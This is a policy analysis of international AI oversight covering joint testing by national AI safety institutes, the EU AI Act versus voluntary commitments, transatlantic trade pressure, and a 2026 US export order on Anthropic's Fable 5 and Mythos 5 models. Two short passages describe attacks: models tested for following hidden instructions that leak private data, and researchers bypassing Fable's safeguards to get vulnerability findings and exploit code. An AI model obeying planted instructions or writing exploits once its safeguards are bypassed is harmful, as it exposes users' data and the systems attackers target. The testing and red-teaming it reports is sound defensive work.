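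Some of the passes were misleading. One model handled private data more safely in Farsi than in English, by 8 percentage points. The Canadian team thought this was only because the model was worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, where its tools failed more often. If so, the model will become less safe in Farsi as it gets better at the language.

British, Australian and EU testers ran the hacking part on two open-weight models, changing one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Making the answers more random worsened one model's results, but the report names one model in its analysis and the other in its summary. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist, but an official who saw only the score would have blamed the model.

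The testers also found that giving an agent more than 2.5 million tokens per attempt barely helped, though they warned that this might not apply to more capable models. AISI has since seen agents break into much harder networks, so the joint results need updating. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

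### Who gets to run the tests

Adan and colleagues reviewed every member's role in the three exercises and found that the leaders also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya judged Kiswahili answers in the second exercise. In the third it wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools. Canada had a similar role, so national income alone doesn't explain how the work was divided. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Kenya or Canada had wanted a larger role.

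In the third exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. According to Adan and colleagues, the records don't show that the division of work caused this, but the Kenyan staff who were well placed to spot grading errors in Kiswahili had no control over the graders.

Limited funding is part of the problem. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the American think tank IAPS, proposes joint funding for a secretariat and for members with fewer resources. France's institute has published advice that costs less to follow, which is to identify first the decision a test will inform and to start with a light version of the test. This helps a small team choose its tests but doesn't give it computers or access to a model.

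### Agreements between pairs of countries

Two countries can share more with each other than a group of ten can. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to develop tests together, exchange staff and share information, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK AI Safety Institutes to work seamlessly with each other*. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also mentions shared access to models. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

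That agreement did not protect Britain's access to American models from US politics. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November. Staff can compare scoring methods during almost any political dispute, but access to an unreleased American model depends on the company and, in practice, on the White House.

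Companies can also make separate agreements with each body, which lets each government examine a model without asking the other for it. Microsoft announced one agreement with CAISI and another with AISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI build on earlier partnerships that it renegotiated to fit Trump's AI policy.

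Britain has the most visible set of partnerships. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries promise to share more information about frontier risks, work on technical standards, and consider staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Australia was still setting up its own institute when it signed a similar memorandum in May 2026, but its testers had already taken part in the Network's exercises.

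### A regulator among researchers

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU AI Office also enforces a law. It was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). It has a practical reason to take part, because the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and a company would find it harder to dispute a method that ten governments have worked on.

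The Office's powers could also make its partners cautious, because developers may be less willing to help AISI if its findings can reach a regulator. The joint exercises have mostly avoided this problem by using models that anyone can download.

### What happens to a finding

Even a sound joint result may not reach the people who could use it. The July 2025 report doesn't name its models, so a hospital can't check whether it uses one that failed. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible while withholding biological and cyber test data and the details of successful attacks. Withholding this material is sensible, since published questions can end up in a model's training data and spoil the test, but it also means that partners sometimes have to trust a conclusion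 without seeing the evidence. They would have to do the same with the classified American benchmarks, and the public repository promised in the Paris Call would hold only non-sensitive findings.

No member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has to act on the Network's findings. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the Network's summary of its second joint testing exercise, cautions against taking the results as a sign that any system is safe or fit for release. If a joint test revealed a serious danger, the EU could use its powers under the AI Act, while Britain and the United States would mostly have to persuade the developer.

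### What mutual recognition would take

Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's test result instead of repeating the test. A developer could have AISI test a model and then submit the result to the EU, which would save time and reduce the number of people with access to an unreleased model.

Governments do this elsewhere. American and European regulators began accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories in 2017, after years of checking how the other side worked. For frontier models, they would need to agree on at least four things:

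- **The test.** They would have to use the same tasks and scoring, and put similar effort into getting the best from the model. The reading test shows why the last of these matters.
- **The tester.** Each government would need to check the other's staff, security and independence from developers, and repeat some tests.
- **The evidence.** The receiving government would need the logs, including confidential ones, or a good reason to do without them.
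- **The version.** A result would have to expire when the developer changed the model or gave it new tools.

A test result from one country would also need some legal effect in another. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so the AI Office could accept a British test as part of a company's evidence. Britain and the US federal government don't require any test before release, so a European result wouldn't meet any legal requirement there.

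In its main public statements in 2026, the Network does not offer mutual recognition. Governments would first have to agree on how to interpret results, which the Network's guidance excludes. The UK–Canada partnership's announced aims are also limited to coordinating tests and sharing information. A government could have made an offer elsewhere, such as in private talks, but these documents contain no sign of one. As a realistic first step, two institutes could test the same unreleased model separately, exchange their full logs, and check whether either would have reached a different decision with the other's result.

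## Whether binding law and voluntary arrangements lead to different conduct

The same few companies deal with Washington, Brussels and London, and they describe their safety work to all three in much the same way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state laws such as California's with the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments of 2024. It found that they all call on developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and publish at least part of their safety framework. Companies were doing some of this before any law required it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code with documents that developers had already published, and found relevant passages in them.

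When a law repeats what companies already promise, making the requirement binding can only change a company's conduct if the company would rather skip a test or wants to change what it promised. A company that is willing to run the test will run it under either binding law or a voluntary arrangement.

### One model, three governments

Take a closed model that an American company trains with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training needs

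5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 35 million chip-hours

or about $70 million at $2 per chip-hour. Suppose the company has a yearly turnover of €10 billion and has signed the EU's Code.

The model's training compute is five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but half of California's, which is 10²⁶. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California, where the company built it, doesn't count it as a frontier model.

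| | US (federal) | California | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Only if the NSA finds that it passes a classified cyber threshold | No | Yes | No frontier AI law |
| Who must be told before release, and when? | Nobody; the company can ask for an assessment during development | Nobody | The Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the line; the AI Office also gets a risk report before release | Nobody |
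| What must be tested before release? | Nothing; the government can test a covered model for up to 30 days if the company agrees | Nothing | At least four risks under the Code: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation | Nothing; AISI tests by agreement |
| Who must be told of a serious incident after release? | Nobody under the June 2026 order | Nobody, for this model | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | Nobody under a frontier AI law |
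| What happens if the company refuses? | No legal penalty, but perhaps pressure from the White House | Not applicable | Orders to reduce the risk, a fine of up to €300 million, or removal from the market | No legal penalty |

Suppose a company starts training a model in January and plans to launch it in June. The Commission hears about the model in January, while officials in Washington and London may not know it exists. In the spring the company runs one set of tests. It puts the results in its report to the AI Office, gives the US government its 30 days, and lets AISI try to break the safeguards. If it cooperates with everyone, all three governments see similar evidence and the model comes out on the same day everywhere.

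Suppose that AISI finds a way round the safeguards two weeks before the launch, and that a repair would take a month. British officials can only ask the company to wait. The European Commission can't block the launch either. It can act afterwards, but it would probably start by talking to the company. The Commission explains on its AI Act help pages that "technical compliance dialogues" with developers are its first choice, and that it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. British and Commission officials might therefore have nearly the same first conversation with the company, although the company would know that only the Commission could follow it with an order.

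How well that threat deters a company depends on how the penalty compares with the gain from breaking the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of a year's turnover, or about 11 days of sales. A developer that expected to gain more than this by launching a month ahead of its rivals could decide to break the rules and pay, especially if the fine came years later. Losing the European market would hurt much more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the better deterrent, provided companies believe the Commission would use it.

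American law places some limits on the company. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Ropes & Gray advise businesses that run autonomous agents to check whether an agent's actions could count as unauthorised access under the existing computer fraud law. That law allows punishment after a break-in but doesn't require anyone to test for the risk beforehand. The federal government can also use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026.

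### The Brussels effect

The EU's law would matter far beyond Europe if companies followed it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". A company that sells in many countries may find it cheaper to meet the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make two versions of its product. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes this *de facto* effect on companies from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the EU's rules.

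There are good reasons to expect the de facto effect for some duties on frontier models. A developer is not going to spend another $70 million to train a separate model for Europe. If the EU requires it to test whether the model can help with biological weapons, Americans benefit from the same test. Better protection for the weights also helps everyone. But it costs very little to switch off a feature for European users, or to write a document that only the AI Office sees. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team preparing its first report under the Code, which can write for Europe alone or produce something that regulators elsewhere could also accept. The paper argues that the EU should make the second option the easier one, which suggests that companies might not choose it otherwise.

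The broadest evidence for the effect comes from company disclosures. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed data on 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based". A company that mentions the Act in its annual report has not necessarily changed anything because of it.

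Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models, and found that explicit references to the EU AI Act were still rare. Some publishers claimed to comply, others passed responsibility to the model's users, and some argued that their model was not general-purpose and so fell outside the rules. Many of the platform's models are small, so these findings are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google behave.

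The best evidence about the leading developers comes from their safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that law had some influence, though some of the new frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

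A company can meet a law without rewriting its main policy. Anthropic, for example, publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which promises to justify any material change within 30 days. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that this promise follows the wording of California's law almost exactly. This is a clear example of a law changing a company's text, although the law is California's rather than the EU's.

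Companies have also kept products out of Europe, the opposite of a Brussels effect. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU. Apple kept its main AI features off European iPhones until the spring of 2025, and OpenAI released its video generator Sora in Europe more than two months after its American launch. These delays came before the AI Act's duties on models began in August 2025, though critics often blame the Act for such delays. Google was dealing with Ireland's data protection regulator, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Britain, which has no AI Act, also had to wait for Sora. These cases show that a company can treat Europe separately when a rule concerns a product rather than the model inside it.

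Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill has lapsed. Peru has passed two AI laws that resemble the EU's, but analysts doubt that it can enforce them. South Korea has requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, a category similar to the EU's high-risk uses. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with the theory that the Act is one approach among several and governments learn from each other's results. That theory seems closer to what has happened with frontier models. California, for instance, requires a safety framework and incident reports like the EU's, but sets its own threshold and much smaller fines.

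### What happened to the voluntary promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders attack their models before release, protect the weights and report what the models could do. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same subjects.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for proof that it had met them. OpenAI met 25 indicators (83%) and Apple met four (13%). The average across the 16 companies was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero.

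A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public proof that the company had acted. The companies had promised to publish their work for only one of the eight commitments, and a developer has good reasons not to describe its defences against spies. Several of the companies that scored zero on securing model weights, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not mainly model developers, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores can also be too high, because a company gets full marks for a published policy even if its staff ignore it. The 53% figure is therefore a better measure of how much outsiders could check than of how many promises the companies kept. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and recommended that future commitments state what evidence would count and require companies to report it.

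The Seoul commitments were easier to check because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the sixteen original signatories that month and concluded that companies had fallen short. Four more companies joined after the summit, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve published policies, leaving eight of the twenty signatories without one. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, had still not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

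Twelve of the twenty companies published the policy they had promised. This is a fairly good result, since there was no penalty for breaking the promise and no company had published such a policy before 2023. The companies' later use of these policies is less encouraging.

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and coded each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that could substantially speed up research, "e.g. 2x", relative to the 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version dropped the number, and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

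The 75% figure excludes new commitments. Developers added 173, and counting these with the strengthened ones, about 250 changes increased commitment and 230 reduced it. A third of the additions came from one revision by Meta. A count also doesn't measure how much each change matters, and one dropped promise to pause could matter more than a dozen new promises to publish something.

Companies' announcements also failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened their commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Language models did most of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but they agreed much better on whether a commitment had become weaker.

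Whether a commitment is binding matters most for promises to stop, like the one in the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made them depend on what competitors do. Supporters of binding law predict this behaviour.

The companies weakened their pledges, but this does not prove that a law would have made them keep their word. The EU's Code had applied to three of the four since August 2025, and they still weakened theirs, though the Commission could not yet punish anyone. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify material changes. In the revisions that Zhu could compare with an announcement, companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes before the requirement took effect and 67% afterwards. Eight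 revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but nothing in them suggests that it helped. Zhu found no public explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision, which changed 44 commitments.

The French company Mistral is another awkward case for supporters of the AI Act. It is subject to the Act at home and signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments, yet it came last of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, scoring 0.33 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66. The institute that publishes the index campaigns for stricter regulation, but seven outside experts gave the grades. Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered its score. The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, so the next edition will be a fairer test of the Act.

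### What compliance costs

If binding duties change conduct only a little, their cost matters more. Most published estimates concern high-risk uses of AI rather than frontier models. A study for the Commission's 2021 draft, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A company without a quality management system might have to spend up to €330,000 to set one up, a serious expense for a small business.

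The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the technology policy group ITIF, used some of the same research to estimate a total of €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected to how it used their numbers. Both estimates are also out of date, because they predate the rules on general-purpose models and the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules.

There is much less evidence about frontier developers. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had several AI models estimate the work that the original version of New York's RAISE Act would create. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the higher figure comes to $560,000, or 0.8% of the cost of training the model in the example above. New York later rewrote the bill, and a language model's estimate of legal work is only reliable to an order of magnitude.

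The EU's duties are heavier, and no developer appears to have published what they cost. If the company in the example employed 20 specialists to meet them, at €300,000 each a year, it would spend €6 million annually, or 0.06% of its turnover. Even a cost ten times higher would not be a good reason to leave the European market.

Delaying a launch would be far more expensive. If the new model earned €3 million a day, a month's delay would cost €90 million. Neither the AI Act nor California's law makes a company wait for permission, so this cost arises only if a developer finds a problem and decides to fix it before the launch. The public also benefits most from the law in that case. Companies that complain about "compliance costs" may mean the paperwork or the delay, and there is a much better argument for reducing the paperwork.

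### American pressure on EU digital law

The Trump administration objects more to who pays these costs than to the costs themselves. It regards European digital law as a way to take money from American companies. Its main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs or other restrictions.

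In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the USTR threatened "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and named European companies that sell to Americans. TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers* lists Siemens, SAP, Spotify and Mistral among them. The Commission replied that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies". Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that a Section 301 case was already in preparation.

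The same month, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Visa bans don't disrupt trade, and they could make officials hesitate to sign a decision against an American company, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

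In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed discussions with the European Commission about the Digital Markets Act, "really for the first time ever" (quoted in ITIF, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). In July, American lawmakers urged Trump to investigate both that law and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and accused the bloc of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

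The tariffs that Washington proposed in November are separate from the dispute over digital rules. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) appeared during that dispute, but the legal basis for the tariffs is excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). They would apply even if the EU repealed the AI Act.

The lawmakers and Trump complained mainly about competition rules, platform rules and the fines for breaking them, not about the duties on frontier models. But the Commission enforces those duties too, and a fine against OpenAI would add another American company to Trump's list.

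### Who persuaded the EU to retreat

The EU has retreated on AI regulation twice since Trump returned to office. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The announcement came within a day or so of Vance's speech in Paris against excessive regulation, which made it look like a concession. That November, the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI.

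European businesses and politicians had been asking for relief from the AI Act for some time. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* raises the possibility of American influence but notes that the new Commission took office already committed to competitiveness and simpler rules. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness shaped that programme, called for a pause to the high-risk provisions. Sweden's prime minister and the heads of more than 40 European companies also wanted a pause. The pressure took a while to work. In the months before the Omnibus, Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* criticised the Commission for showing no urgency about the Act.

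The content of the Omnibus fits European lobbying much better than a wish to please Washington. It left unchanged the duties and fines for developers of general-purpose models, nearly all of which fall on American companies. Brussels would have reduced these if pleasing Washington had been its main aim. Instead it gave relief to employers, makers of medical devices and machine builders, many of them European. American companies also sell high-risk systems and gain from the delay, and European industry didn't get everything it wanted, since Mistral's duties stayed in place. Trump's Section 301 investigation can't have caused the Omnibus, because the Parliament and the Council had approved it the month before he announced the investigation.

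American pressure may have more effect on enforcement, where the Commission can give way without changing the law. It can ask another round of questions or wait until a trade negotiation is over, and this would be almost impossible to see from outside. The Google fine shows that the Commission will still punish an American company despite threats, at least under a law it has used before. If it opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, as reported, that will be some evidence that the pressure has not stopped it from using the AI Act either.

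### Evidence that could settle the question

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that it was too early to tell how the new laws would affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves. As of December 2026, the Commission has had its powers for only four months, but the kinds of evidence to look for are fairly clear.

The most useful evidence would be a record of decisions inside companies. Published frameworks can't show whether a developer added a test because of the AI Act, or whether an executive overruled the safety team before a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information, who would check a company's practices and its public claims. Such auditors could record how often a bad test result delayed a model and whether staff cited a legal duty as the reason. The September accord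 between the White House and six companies calls for outside auditors, so some of this information may soon exist, though the public may never see it.

Signatories of the Code must send the AI Office every update to their framework within five business days, and Zhu points out that the Office could use these updates now to measure unannounced changes by every signatory. If signatories keep weakening their commitments as fast after August 2026 as before, the power to fine has probably had little effect. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes, which could provide evidence that companies would not volunteer.

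Changes in the law offer a better test than comparisons between companies, because careful developers may be the first to sign a code. New York's act takes effect in January 2027, and researchers could check whether developers then report incidents they would previously have kept quiet. They could also compare models just above and just below a legal threshold. If developers test a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations much more thoroughly than one at 0.9 × 10²⁵, the EU's law is a likely reason. However, few models are that close to the threshold, and a developer may stop training just below it to avoid the duties.

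A single case might be more persuasive than any of these statistics. Sooner or later a government tester will find a serious problem in a model that its developer is determined to release. If the company delays the launch at AISI's request, voluntary testing will have worked where its critics expect it to fail. If the company goes ahead and the Commission then makes it fix or withdraw the model, there will be at least one clear example of binding law changing what a frontier developer does.

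## Who may use American models and chips

The European Commission can order a frontier model off the market but has never done so. In June 2026 the US government came close to such an order, using export law. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and within hours the models were unavailable to everyone.

The US government can treat a frontier model as a strategic asset, much like an advanced chip, and decide which foreigners may use it. Banks, hospitals and security agencies in allied countries have come to rely on the same model as a service, and the US government can cut off their access.

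### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, refuses many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and repair software flaws. Organisations in more than 15 countries had used Mythos this way before the government stepped in, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

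At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

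The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to point out several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

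Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The company argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

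The government had better reasons for acting quickly than for the restriction it chose. Three days after the launch, officials could not be sure how far the bypass went, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A short suspension for everyone would have been a reasonable precaution. But the letter restricted access by nationality, so on paper it barred a Canadian bank's security team from using Fable but not an American criminal.

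Access came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public, worldwide | Glasswing members |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | Public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |
| By 10 September | Public, worldwide | Also the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, work with officials on standards for later models, and tell them about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised the government expanded early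 access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane pointed out, the letter sets no criteria for this and offers no hearing or appeal. Customers have no right to a warning either, so a German company that builds its products on Fable could suddenly lose the model again.

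### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground could justify keeping Fable from a Chinese spy, but it is hard to see how it covers civilians in countries such as Norway.

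There is also a more basic problem, which is that the export rules may not cover remote use of a model. Under those rules, a company that gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and reads the answer, and never sees the weights or the code. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that the existing law doesn't cover it.

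Commerce's best argument that a chat with Fable is an export is probably distillation, in which a user asks a model enough questions to copy some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make compiled software an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable one.

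No court has settled the matter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The government can therefore threaten to reimpose them. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the 2 June order, which calls its testing arrangement voluntary.

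Kessler also said that such letters don't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This matters to allies because they would normally expect the State Department to consider the effect on them.

### What became of the "trusted partners" scheme

The G7 leaders met at Evian three days after the order. At the opening dinner, allied representatives talked with the Americans, mainly Lutnick, about letting selected "trusted partners" use the restricted models. One diplomat told Reuters that a partner could be a country or a company, so who would qualify remained undecided. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both gain if people and companies can safely use the best models (B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover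 tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026)).

The G7 does not appear to have announced any such scheme since. Lutnick used the phrase in a letter on 26 June that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence for Mythos 5, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. These partners were American organisations. OpenAI announced the same day that it would release its next model first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. So in June Washington approved a list of organisations, and allied governments had to make their own arrangements.

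ENISA's experience shows how slow that could be. On 1 June, before the order, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to admit the agency to Glasswing. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA had gained access by September, three months after the first partners. The American order caused only part of this delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also attributes it to months of wrangling over how ENISA could use the model, which is now restricted to defence. By the time the Commission confirmed the access, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

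The programme has grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO, so allies have some access. But they have no agreed way to join and no assurance that they will get the next model.

### The security case and the allied case

A model that finds flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. If defenders get it a few weeks before everyone else, they can repair the most important systems. Each additional user makes this head start harder to protect, because a spy could steal an account or bribe an employee. American officials can also supervise an American power company more easily than they can supervise a foreign ministry. Allies benefit from repairs made in the United States as well, since a hospital in Lyon is safer if Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows.

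This is a good argument for starting with a short list, but a weaker one for making the list entirely American. No US organisation is likely to examine the control software of a Dutch water company. If the Dutch can't use the model either, any flaws in that software stay open until somebody else finds them. A well-guarded security agency in an allied country is also a smaller risk than many private companies in the United States.

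The allies' main problem is that they can't plan. In an Associated Press story, Zach Meyers of the think tank CERRE described "a general anxiety" in Europe about relying on other countries for strategic infrastructure. Carney said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". No government can promise its citizens that while the best models run on servers subject to another country's export law. For routine work, the solution is fairly simple. A tax office that uses Fable to answer letters can keep a second model ready, though it will lose some quality if it switches. But a cyber agency that depends on Mythos has no close substitute.

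Europe and Canada had begun to look for alternatives before the order of 12 June. At the start of the month, the European Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty that included plans to strengthen European AI. Canada had also announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. The order gave supporters of both plans a strong example, and Carney used it within days.

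The largest European project is a €20 billion fund, proposed by the Commission in February 2025, for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is enough in principle to train a frontier model. Most of the chips would probably come from Nvidia, an American company, in which case Europe would depend on the United States for hardware instead of models.

That would still be an improvement for Europe. The US government can end access to Fable in an evening by sending a letter, while chips already installed in Finland will keep working, at least until they need replacing. But Europe's own models may be less safe. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the *AI Safety Index*, so a government that switched to its models might get more dependable access but weaker safeguards.

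### How Washington sorted its allies for chips

The United States had already tried dividing the world into groups for chips. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule:

| Treatment | Countries | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | The US and 18 allies, including Canada, the UK, Japan, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Finland | No national limit |
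| Capped | Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Austria, Estonia, Switzerland, Israel and India | About 50,000 per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Barred | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

The rule measured chips by their processing performance. For this, Commerce multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

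989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The cap for each country was 790 million, so

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

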